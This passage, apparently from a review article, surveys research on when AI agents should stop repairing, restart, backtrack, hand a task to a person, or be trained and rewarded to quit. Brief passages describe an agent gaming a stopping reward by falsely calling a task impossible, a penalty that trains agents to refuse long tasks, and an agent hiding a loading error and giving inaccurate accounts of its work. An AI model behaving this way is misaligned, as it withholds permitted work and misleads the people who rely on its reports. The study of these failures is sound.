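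### When another repair does more harm than good

Many harnesses have one model check an answer and another revise it if the check fails. Repeating this can do harm, because if the checker wrongly rejects a correct answer, the reviser can break it. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for when to stop.

Let b be the probability that the current answer is correct. A repair turns a wrong answer into a correct one with probability α, and a correct answer into a wrong one with probability β. The expected gain from one more repair is

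G = (1 − b)α − bβ

The gain is positive only if b is below α/(α + β), so the harness should stop repairing once b reaches that boundary. If repair fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 20% of correct ones, the boundary is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. At b = 0.5, another repair adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a correct answer, but at b = 0.7 it subtracts 5.

The boundary depends on how good the repairs are. It ranged from about 0.29 to 0.95 in the settings Wu and colleagues measured, so an answer with a 70% chance of being correct needed more work in one setting and should have been left alone in another.

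The checker judged each answer eight times, and b was estimated by applying Bayes' rule to the votes. α and β were estimated from up to 300 labelled repairs. In a test on school mathematics problems with a deliberately mismatched prompt, 70.0% of the first answers were correct, but only 11.6% were correct after five compulsory repairs. With the stopping rule, 72.2% were correct after an average of 0.72 repairs.

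Most of that benefit came from not repairing, since the 2.2-point gain over the first answers could be due to chance. In a setting where repairs usually helped, five compulsory rounds raised the score from 74.0% to 87.5%, while the rule, which stops repairs early, reached only 84.5%.

The rule also needs a checker that can tell good answers from bad ones. One checker accepted correct answers only about 3 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With that checker, the rule reduced accuracy from 80.3% to 22.3%. A cruder safeguard, which kept the earlier answer unless a new one received at least five more of the eight votes, kept accuracy at 79.3%.

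Wu and colleagues used small, older models on short tasks, and their rule compares one more repair only with stopping, not with a fresh start. But another of their tests suggests that a fresh start can be safer, because a new attempt doesn't carry over the damage from the last one. Repeated rewriting raised accuracy to 87% after two rounds, but after the researchers introduced the mismatched prompt, accuracy fell to 12% by the sixth round. When the model wrote a new answer each time instead, accuracy stayed between 47% and 85%.

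### A small model that watches for failure

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to stop failing runs and tested what a fresh run should receive from the old one. Their system, FailFast-RestartSmart, works on bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The monitor has 0.6 billion parameters and the agent it watched, Qwen3.6-27B, has 27 billion, so the monitor adds less than 1% to the computation.

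At each step, the monitor reads the description of the bug, the agent's last eight steps and its latest change to the code. It learned from 11 runs on each training bug, with three kinds of signal:

- **The final result:** whether the run eventually fixed the bug.
- **Progress along the way:** the researchers replayed the agent's commands and measured how many of the tests that the bug had broken would pass after each edit.
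- **Comparisons:** the monitor learned to score successful runs above failed ones at a similar stage, using bugs that the agent sometimes fixed and sometimes didn't.

The progress signal is useful because the final result reveals little about any single step. An agent might fix half the broken tests by step 30 and still fail the task.

The monitor can't raise an alarm in the first 20 of the 100 steps, when its scores are unreliable. After that, it needs several bad scores to raise one. The researchers choose how many it needs, and the threshold for a bad score, to keep the false-positive rate within a target. That rate is the share of runs that would have succeeded but that the monitor stops.

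With a 5% target and no restarts, the monitor saved 20.4% of the tokens, while a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%. At a 25% target, the monitor caught 68.3% of the failing runs and the step rule caught 50.9%. The content of the recent steps therefore predicted failure better than the length of the run did.

#### How false alarms cancel the gain

After an alarm, the harness restarts the same model with a fresh budget and no record of the earlier conversation. In a cold restart, the agent gets nothing from the old run. With RestartSmart, it can inspect the old run's code changes and apply or remove them. The changes start out unapplied, and the prompt includes a note that they may be correct, incomplete or wrong, with an instruction to reproduce the bug before trying them.

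Without the monitor, Qwen3.6-27B fixed the bug in 66.6% of runs. At the 25% target, cold restarts raised this to only 66.8%, while RestartSmart raised it to 71.8%. Scaling the measured rates up to 1,000 runs shows why the results differ.

| Out of 1,000 runs | Cold restart | Old changes offered |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed without the monitor | 666 | 666 |
| Successful runs stopped by mistake | 160 | 160 |
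| Of these, lost because the restart fails | 44 | 14 |
| Failing runs stopped correctly | 228 | 228 |
| Of these, rescued by the restart | 46 | 66 |
| Final successes | 668 | 718 |

The cold restart rescues 46 runs and loses 44, for a net gain of two. Offering the old changes rescues 20 more runs and loses 30 fewer.

The monitor stopped 388 runs, of which 160 would have succeeded, so the average chance of success from continuing (V in the restart rule) was 41%. A cold restart succeeded in 42% of these cases, so there was almost no reason to interrupt them. Restarts with the old changes available succeeded in 55%.

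The balance would be worse for a stronger agent. If 800 of the 1,000 runs would have succeeded, and all the other rates stayed the same, cold restarts would rescue about 28 runs and lose 53. Offering the old changes would rescue 40 and lose 17. The other rates would probably change too, but a monitor can spoil more runs when more of them would have succeeded.

#### What the extra tokens bought

RestartSmart used 43.8% more tokens than the ordinary runs, while cold restarts used 18.2% more. Part of the difference arises because the old run continues after the alarm until it has made an edit and then gone five steps without another, so that the harness doesn't save a half-finished fix. When the harness saved the changes immediately, it lost 18.8% of the wrongly stopped runs, up from 8.8%.

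Some of RestartSmart's advantage may therefore come from letting good runs finish their fix. A developer could get some of the same benefit from a monitor that interrupts fewer good runs.

The 5.2-point gain for Qwen3.6-27B has a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.6 points. Two other models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-31B, gained 3 to 4 points, but neither model's advantage over a cold restart was statistically reliable on its own. All the tests used one set of bugs and one harness. A developer with a different kind of task would need many recorded runs and some way to measure partial progress.

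Wang and colleagues also tried letting the run continue while a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, sent the agent advice. Success rose by 4.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B and fell by 3.2 points for Qwen3.6-27B. Neither change was statistically reliable, but the drop suggests that advice can disrupt an agent that was doing well.

### What a new attempt should remember

Wang and colleagues carried over code because they had noticed that long written summaries led the new run to return to the old reasoning. They give no figures for that comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested written memory directly, using the screw puzzle.

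They took 24 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed attempts, restarted the puzzle and gave the agent one of three memories:

- **Cleared history:** the agent saw nothing from before the restart.
- **Full history:** the agent kept its ordinary record of the failed attempt, including a summary made at the restart.
- **Written summary:** the agent wrote a structured account of what it had tried, why it might have failed and what to do next.

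The agent solved none of the 72 puzzles. In a smaller repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, all 54 attempts also failed. In the first set, 79% of attempts ended in exactly the same dead end as before. In the repeat, this happened in 12 of 18 attempts with a cleared history, 16 of 18 with the full history and 15 of 18 with a summary.

The summaries contained few useful lessons. All 24 in the first set attributed the failure to faulty actions or missing observations. None identified the real cause, which was that the free holes had run out. None proposed a different plan, and 15 recommended resuming the failed one.

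No group had any successes, so the experiment can't show which memory is best. Each attempt lasted at most five minutes, and the puzzles may have been too hard. The recorded histories also often ended before the final dead-end screen, so the agents may have lacked evidence of why they failed. But the experiment shows that asking an agent to reflect on a failure doesn't guarantee a useful lesson. In the fabricated dead-end searches, agents also switched less often when their history contained a misleading trail.

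An agent can test old code changes in the new run, which gives them an advantage over a mistaken explanation. If it is fixing a bug, it can apply the old patch and see whether the bug is gone. In the screw puzzle, a restart erased all the progress, so only the explanation could carry over.

In the installation example, the agent should carry over facts that the next agent can check, because a cold restart may choose Python 3.12 again. These facts are that the documentation lists Python 3.9 to 3.11 as supported, that the pinned library has no prebuilt copy for 3.12, and that the library raised an error when it loaded. The agent shouldn't save its code changes, since the patched build file belongs to the approach it is abandoning. It should also leave out any guess that the old run only needed one more package, or at least clearly label it as a guess.

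### Rolling back part of a run

An agent doesn't always have to start over. Lu, Weng and colleagues (*BEAP-Agent*, 2026) built an agent that uses desktop programs and can go back several steps. They had observed that agents usually notice a mistake only after several more actions, so undoing the last action is often not enough.

The system treats a task as a branching set of routes. One component writes a plan, another clicks and types, and a third tracks progress and decides whether to continue, go back, finish or give up. To go back, the agent takes actions that should restore an earlier state, and the third component checks whether they did. If so, the system records the failed route and writes a new plan that avoids it.

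On OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks, BEAP-Agent succeeded on 28.2%, compared with 26.3% without backtracking. The difference is about seven tasks, and Lu and colleagues report no margin of error. The agent tried to backtrack on 35.8% of the tasks, so most of these attempts didn't change the final result. It used GPT-4o and a small model for using screens, both far behind the best agents of late 2026.

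Only 65.5% of the attempts to backtrack reached a valid earlier state. A harness that saves the machine's entire state can restore it more reliably, but it can't reverse a sent email or a payment. The agent has to check what was restored before building on it.

### Separating control from the work

In most harnesses, the model that carries out the task also decides whether to change course, with the whole history in front of it. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, gave that decision to a separate controller. It assigns work to other agents, called workers, and goes through four stages each time:

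1. **Assess:** update a short account of what the run has established.
2. **Propose:** list possible next moves, without seeing how much budget is left.
3. **Evaluate:** decide which move is worth its cost, now taking the remaining budget into account.
4. **Dispatch:** write the worker's instructions and choose which earlier results it will see.

Hiding the budget at the second stage keeps options that would use much of it, such as a fresh start, from being ruled out too early. The last stage lets the controller start one worker with no earlier results while another repairs the existing work. The old results stay in storage, so a fresh attempt doesn't discard them.

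The researchers compared the four-stage controller with a simpler one that had the same workers but chose each move in a single call, using its full history. On ProgramBench, agents must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that they can run but not read. With GPT-5.5 and a budget of 1,200 model calls, the four-stage controller passed 71.5% of the hidden tests on average, the simpler one passed 63.7%, and OpenAI's Codex passed 58.0%.

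Much of this may reflect how long each controller kept working. The simpler controller used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls with GPT-5.5, while the four-stage version used nearly all of its calls across the models tested. But the number of calls didn't explain every result. With Claude Opus 4.8, the simpler controller roughly doubled its calls as its budget grew, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%.

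The extra deliberation also used part of the budget. With Opus 4.8 and 400 calls, the four-stage controller scored 56.6%, about 6 points below the simpler one. With 1,200 calls, it scored 67.2% and moved ahead. An elaborate controller therefore makes little sense for a task that an agent can finish in a few dozen steps.

An agent may judge its own approach less reliably than a controller would. On difficult mathematical proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers were more confident in a correct proof than an incorrect one only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, while the controller's verdicts favored the correct proof 88% of the time. The gap was smaller with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and almost vanished for GPT-5.5 on one set of reasoning problems. Dahal and colleagues also changed several things at once, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the separate stages, the shorter history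 or the stored results produced the gains.

### Handing the task to a person

If no approach is worth the remaining effort, the agent should hand the task to a person, with enough information to continue without repeating the failed work or running into problems caused by what the agent left behind. When OpenClaw stops a loop, its message gives the tool's name and the number of identical calls, which shows why the turn ended but not what state the machine is in.

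A useful report on the installation would be short.

| What the person needs | What the agent could report |
|---|---|
| What it tried | Python 3.12 with an older library release, a patched build file and code that discards a loading error |
| Why it dropped the approach | The documentation supports only Python 3.9 to 3.11, and the library still fails to load properly |
| What remains changed | The old library is still installed, and the patch and the error-discarding code are still in place |
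| What it needs | Permission to install Python 3.11 |

The third row is easy to leave out, and omitting it can do the most harm, because a person who doesn't know about the discarded error might trust the program's figures.

If the obstacle is a permission barrier, such as an employer's ban on other Python versions, the agent should stop and ask rather than look for a way around it.

The agent's account may also be wrong, as the summaries in the screw puzzle were, so the harness should write part of the report itself. It can list every changed file, compare the installed packages with those at the start, and attach any command that failed. The agent still has to explain why it abandoned the approach, but the person can check that explanation against the record. The harness should make the comparison after any rollback, because the agent may wrongly believe it has restored the machine.

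## Training agents to turn back

Besides using monitors and restart rules, developers can try to train the model itself to notice a failing approach and change course without outside help. Models learn this poorly from ordinary training methods, so some researchers have begun to add failed attempts to the training data.

### What ordinary training leaves out

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example solutions, which usually contain only the steps that led to the right answer. Such an example of the installation task would choose Python 3.11, install the program and start it. It would not include the state of the machine after two patches on Python 3.12, so a model trained on such examples has nothing to imitate when it reaches that state.

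In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with mazes. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 30,000 correct solutions, then tested it at about 2,500 dead ends, where it could reach the goal only by reversing its last move. On average, the model gave that move a probability of 0.0068. In 2,422 of the dead ends, the probability was zero.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks itself, and training makes the choices that earned a reward more likely. Coding agents typically get a reward only at the end, 1 if the final result passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. A common method called GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and gives every action in an attempt the same score.

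Suppose an agent makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so every action in a successful attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73. Every action in a failed attempt scores about −0.58. If the agent read the documentation in a failed attempt, training discourages that step too. If it wasted 30 steps on patches before switching to Python 3.11 and succeeding, training encourages the patches as much as the switch.

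Over enough attempts, these errors tend to average out, because useless patches are more common in failed attempts. But a long coding attempt can take hours, so developers can't run many. And if all eight attempts fail, every action scores zero and the agent learns nothing from its hardest tasks.

### Teaching a model where to return

Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, turned failed attempts into examples of recovery. Their method, Pyligent, has four parts:

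1. **Correct chains.** The model trains on correct solutions, which teach it the format and give it a reasonable chance of proposing valid steps.
2. **Checked exploration.** The model continues from partly finished solutions, and a validator (a program that knows the task's rules) checks each step. The exploration begins near the end of each solution, where little can go wrong, and moves back towards the start.
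3. **Labelled return points.** Each failed branch becomes a training example. The input is the whole branch, including the mistake, and the right output is an instruction to return to the point where the branch left a workable path.
4. **Continuation after recovery.** The software deletes the failed branch, inserts a short note about what went wrong, and trains the model to take a correct next step. Without the note, the model might make the same mistake again.

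How far back an agent goes matters because one step is not enough if the whole branch is bad, while going too far throws away useful work.

Beresnev and colleagues tested small models on three kinds of puzzle. In the hidden graph puzzle, the model moves through a network but sees only the exits from its current position. The Sudoku grids are four by four, and in one version the model also explains each move. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks.

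| Puzzle | Solved after training on correct solutions only | Solved after Pyligent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| Sudoku, expert | 48% | 66% |
| Sudoku with explanations, mixed | 31% | 58% |
| Sudoku with explanations, expert | 20% | 34% |
| Blocksworld | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The hidden graph puzzles give the clearest evidence of turning back. The Pyligent model went back about twice per puzzle, and 48% of those moves returned it to exactly the last position before the mistake. It took 11 steps on average, compared with 24 for the model trained only on correct solutions.

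On the other puzzles, the failed branches account for less of the gain. In mixed Sudoku, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model once on all the data Pyligent had collected, including the failed branches. It solved 69% or 74% of the puzzles, depending on the exploration method, so much of the improvement from 65% to 82% came from repeatedly exploring and retraining. Extra training on failed branches made the model better at choosing where to return to, but usually lowered the share of puzzles it solved.

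The abstract gives a gain of 13 points on Blocksworld, although the detailed results show 21. Backtracking played a part in only about 11% of the tasks that Pyligent solved but the comparison model didn't, so most of the gain came from better forward planning. On 42.5% of the tasks, neither model found a solution. Backtracking mattered more on long plans, and contributed to roughly half of the few successes on plans of 28 actions.

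These puzzles also make failure easy to see. A position in the hidden graph has no exits, or a Sudoku row contains the same number twice. The results show that a model can learn where to return once a branch has visibly failed. They are much weaker evidence about cases like the installation, where every patch works and the agent still has to question the plan.

### Branching from saved states

Real software has tests for the finished work but no validator that can check each step. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model itself work out where a failed attempt went wrong.

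After each turn, their system saves the machine's entire disk along with the agent's conversation. It forbids background processes, so the disk holds everything needed to resume. When an attempt fails, the same model, in another role, reads the log and test results and suggests points to return to. In a further role, it picks one of these points and writes the first new step. The system restores the state saved at that point, carries out the step and lets the agent continue.

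The new step has to read like the agent's own next action. When the researchers instead put the advice in a message from the user, the agent often repeated the advice or quoted details of tests it wasn't supposed to know about. Such a run makes a poor training example because an agent working alone won't receive such a message.

#### Finding more successful runs

Before any training, models solved more tasks with SPROUT than with repeated fresh attempts. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% with one attempt and 68.1% with four. With SPROUT, it solved 85.8% and used less than half the tokens of the four attempts. Kimi K3 solved 72.3% with one attempt, 92.0% with four, and 98.2% with SPROUT.

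The comparison favours SPROUT, because its reviewer sees the test results, which a fresh attempt doesn't have. When the reviewer learned only that an attempt had failed, Luna solved 53.1%. When the system restored a saved state without a new first step, Luna solved 49.6%, not much more than with a single attempt. Both versions ran only about half as many branches, which may explain part of the drop. But the result is consistent with the earlier cold restarts, where a fresh attempt often failed again.

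Learning from each failure also helped more than trying many branches at once. Luna solved 76.1% of the tasks when eight branches were chosen in a single review. It solved 91.2%, and used about 30% fewer tokens, when up to eight branches were run one at a time, each after a review of the last.

#### Updating the model

For reinforcement learning, SPROUT makes eight attempts at each task, two fresh and three branching from each of those. If at least one fresh attempt succeeds, the branches continue without a suggested step, and training uses only the actions after the branch point. If both fail, the reviewer suggests new directions.

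Suppose both fresh attempts fail and two of the six branches succeed. Each successful branch scores +1, the failed branches score 0, and the two original attempts score about −0.58. The first successful branch from each original attempt also gets credit for the steps it inherited, so the positive and negative scores partly cancel on those shared steps. After the branch point, training discourages the old direction and encourages the new one, which comes much closer to identifying the approach the agent should have dropped.

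Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B this way on 2,115 coding tasks and compared it with a copy trained by standard GRPO on the same tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before training | Standard GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 51 | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

SPROUT outscored GRPO by an average of 13.9 points, and each training step took 39.5% less time. Its leads on individual benchmarks amount to about 5, 8 and 22 tasks. Part of the average lead comes from GRPO making the model worse on two of the benchmarks. On DeepSWE, SPROUT solved only about four more tasks than the untrained model.

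None of these figures measures how often the trained agent turns back on its own, and the training may not teach it to. The system deletes the failed steps before the agent continues, so the agent practises choosing better at the branch point but rarely practises noticing, twenty steps later, that it chose badly. In the installation example, SPROUT would probably teach the agent to read the list of supported versions before its first command. That would be useful, but it wouldn't help an agent that had already made three patches. Pyligent keeps the failed branch in the training example, which is closer to what such an agent needs.

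### When a reward at the end is enough

Reinforcement learning with a simple reward can teach some backtracking. After fine-tuning their models on correct maze solutions, Saha and colleagues trained them on 12,000 more mazes, rewarding correct paths and a readable format. At the dead ends, the average probability of reversing the last move rose from 0.0068 to 0.1537 in Qwen3-8B, and from 0.0647 to 0.1687 in the smaller SmolLM3-3B.

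The results behind the average were very uneven. Qwen3-8B still gave the reversing move zero probability at 1,824 of the roughly 2,500 dead ends. At the others, the average works out to about 0.57. The model had learned to recognise only a minority of the dead ends fairly well.

Reinforcement learning also improved recovery in mathematics. The researchers inserted an irrelevant step from another problem into a partial solution and let the model continue. Models trained with reinforcement learning were 4 to 29 percentage points more likely to keep a correct final answer than comparable models trained on example solutions.

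But reinforcement learning also narrowed the range of routes the models tried. When software blocked every move into a wall, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B solved 62.6% of 500 mazes, while the version with further reinforcement learning solved only 39.2%. Turning back is less useful to an agent that has few other routes to try. The narrower range could also make restarting less useful, since a new attempt would be more likely to repeat the old one.

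### An undo button without training

Giving a model the option to turn back doesn't teach it when to do so. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on Spatial-Gym, a set of 500 grid puzzles. The player draws a path from start to end, one step at a time, while obeying rules such as keeping different colours apart. People solve 98% of the puzzles. In one version, the models could undo their moves.

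| Model | Solved without undo | Solved with undo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11.4% | 9.6% |
| Nemotron 49B | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| R1 Distill 32B | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Magistral Small | 2.6% | 5.3% |

The four weaker models improved, and three of the four stronger ones got worse. One percentage point is only five puzzles, so most of these changes could be luck, but GPT-OSS 120B solved 29 fewer puzzles.

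That model reached the end point in 94% of puzzles with undo and 85% without it. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that undoing moves led models towards shorter paths, although many puzzles require a detour. A program that always takes the shortest path solves 6.4% of puzzles. Imitating it would raise scores below 6.4% and lower scores above it, which is roughly what happened.

The stronger models also used undo less. The researchers suspect that these models' training rewarded confident answers and discouraged self-correction, but they didn't test this. They trained one small model on the puzzles using reinforcement learning with undo switched off, which raised its score from 2.6% to 3.6%. Since no model was taught to use undo, the results don't show whether training would fix the problem.

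### Rewarding an agent for stopping

If no approach is likely to work, the agent should stop and say so, and a reward based only on success gives it no reason to. Suppose a developer pays 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.2 for an honest report of an obstacle. Each step costs 0.005, and the agent has 40 steps left. If it has a chance V of succeeding and would use all 40 steps, continuing is worth

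V − 40 × 0.005 = V − 0.2

Stopping is worth 0.2, so continuing pays only if V is above 0.4.

The threshold is the stopping reward plus the penalty for the remaining steps, so a larger stopping reward makes the agent give up more easily.

| Reward for stopping | Chance of success needed to continue | Agent with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | Continues |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Continues |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | Stops |
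| 0.8 | 1.0 | Stops |

With a stopping reward of 0.5, an agent with a 60% chance of success gets 0.5 for stopping and only 0.4 on average for continuing, so training would teach it to abandon an approach that usually works. If an honest report is really worth only 0.2 to the developer, the developer loses 0.2 on average each time the agent stops this way.

The penalty per step can have the same effect on long tasks. With a stopping reward of 0.2, the agent needs a 70% chance of success to continue when 100 steps are left, but only 25% when 10 are left. A developer who sets the penalty using short tasks may therefore train an agent that refuses long ones.

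In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar rule without step costs, where a model stops as soon as its chance of success falls below the stopping reward. They prove that the rule is never worse than always continuing if the model knows that chance exactly. In practice, they estimated the chance with a small network that read the model's internal activity. On difficult mathematics problems, the model Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered all of them. When it dropped 90% of its answers partway through, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for other stopping methods. They tested the rule on mathematics and on avoiding toxic text, but not on agents with tools.

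#### Testing before deciding

The threshold of 0.4 is based on the assumption that the agent must either stop now or use all 40 steps. The agent could instead run a short test before deciding. Suppose its plan has a 40% chance of being sound. A sound plan succeeds 80% of the time and an unsound one 5% of the time, so V is 0.35. Using all 40 steps is then worth 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 for stopping.

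Now suppose a five-step test would show whether the plan is sound. The test costs 0.025. If the plan is sound, the agent continues for 35 steps, which is worth 0.8 − 0.175 = 0.625. If it isn't, the agent stops and gets 0.2. The expected value is

0.4 × 0.625 + 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.025 = 0.345

Running a test that could rescue the plan is better than either stopping or continuing blindly. A reward that makes agents stop as soon as V drops below 0.4 would discourage them from running that test.

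#### When stopping prevents learning

A reward for stopping can also keep an agent from improving early in training. Suppose the agent succeeds on a type of task 30% of the time. Continuing with 40 steps left is worth 0.1 and stopping is worth 0.2, so it learns to stop. With practice, it might have reached 80%, where continuing is worth 0.6. But once it always stops, it has no successful runs to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) addresses a collapse of this kind in training that penalises errors.

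Researchers who train models to decline questions have tried varying the reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a paper on search agents, gives a larger reward for declining a question that the model usually gets wrong. It sets a minimum for the model's estimated chance of answering correctly, so that the model doesn't learn to decline every hard question, and it reduces the reward if the model's behaviour starts to collapse.

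*TIAR* (2026) starts from a scheme that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of being right is above 50%. It replaces the 0 with a reward that ranges from +1, when all the model's sampled attempts fail, to −1, when they all succeed. The break-even point is still 50%, but declining an easy question now gets a negative reward.

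A developer could use a similar scheme for an agent by resuming it from saved states to estimate its chance of success. The developer would also need to check that each obstacle the agent reports is real. Otherwise, the agent could collect the reward by calling a difficult task impossible.

### The missing experiment on workarounds

A limited search of recent preprints found no study that trained an agent to treat workaround depth or an unsupported setup as evidence that its plan is wrong, though one may exist. Pyligent instead learns from broken rules, SPROUT from failed tests, and the maze models from whether they reached the goal.

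The nearest approach trains an external monitor instead of the agent. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to predict failure from an agent's three most recent actions and their results. The monitor might have learned to recognise workarounds, but nobody checked. Its labels also have a familiar weakness, because every step in a failed run counts as a reason to stop, including the sensible early ones.

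StopLoss suggests a way to test whether a signal adds anything to effort alone, by comparing failing and successful runs at moments when they had cost about the same. When Liang and colleagues did this, the monitor gave the failing run the higher risk score 62% of the time in one setting, where chance would be 50%. A rule based only on the number of steps scored between 47% and 53% across four settings. Matching the runs by cost removes much of the difference in length, so this doesn't prove that length is useless as a signal.

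#### Data

The experiment needs saved states from many installations and repairs, with a record of each workaround and the earlier choice that made it necessary. Repeated attempts from each state, as in the sunk-cost test, would show whether the current approach or an alternative succeeds more often. The more successful option becomes the label for that state. With 16 attempts for each of the two options, 500 states would take 16,000 attempts, about as many as Shen and colleagues ran.

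The training states should include cases where the warning sign is misleading. Otherwise, the agent could score well by turning back whenever it saw a deep chain.

| Saved state | Likely best action |
|---|---|
| Three dependent workarounds, with a supported version available | Return to the choice of version |
| Three dependent workarounds on old software with no cleaner route | Continue |
| Three unrelated workarounds on a sound plan | Continue |
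| An unsupported version, no workarounds yet, and a version limit that matters | Switch now |
| An unsupported version, no workarounds yet, and an out-of-date limit | Continue |
| Dependent workarounds, with the supported version forbidden | Report the conflict and ask |

Each training example should keep the whole history, including the workarounds, as Pyligent does with failed branches. The output would be the best action and, if the agent should go back, the exact choice to return to.

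#### Controls

The researchers would train several copies of the same model on the same states:

- One copy gets the measured labels.
- Another gets only the final result of each run, to show whether the labels teach anything that ordinary rewards don't.
- A third gets the same labels in shuffled order. It sees just as many examples of turning back, but they have no connection to the workarounds.

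The test should use software absent from the training data, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising that "no module named distutils" means the wrong version of Python. It should match states by the number of steps taken and the budget left, and score both turning back too late and abandoning an approach too early, as described earlier.

The researchers also need a consistent way to record what the agent does next. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), a study of agents on machine-learning tasks, sorts changes between attempts into refining an approach, abandoning it for a fundamentally different one, and moving back towards a conventional human solution. An agent that switches to Python 3.11 would be both abandoning its approach and moving back towards a conventional solution, so the researchers should record the two separately.

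Suppose the copy trained on the measured labels turns back in 70% of the states with deep chains and bad plans, and the copy trained on shuffled labels in 40%. If both turn back in 15% of the equally long runs with unrelated workarounds and sound plans, the first copy has learned something specific about when to change approach. If the first copy's rate in those runs is also 30 points higher than the second's, it has mostly learned to give up on difficult runs. Testing on the old software would then show whether the first copy can tell a deep chain on a sound plan from one on a bad plan.
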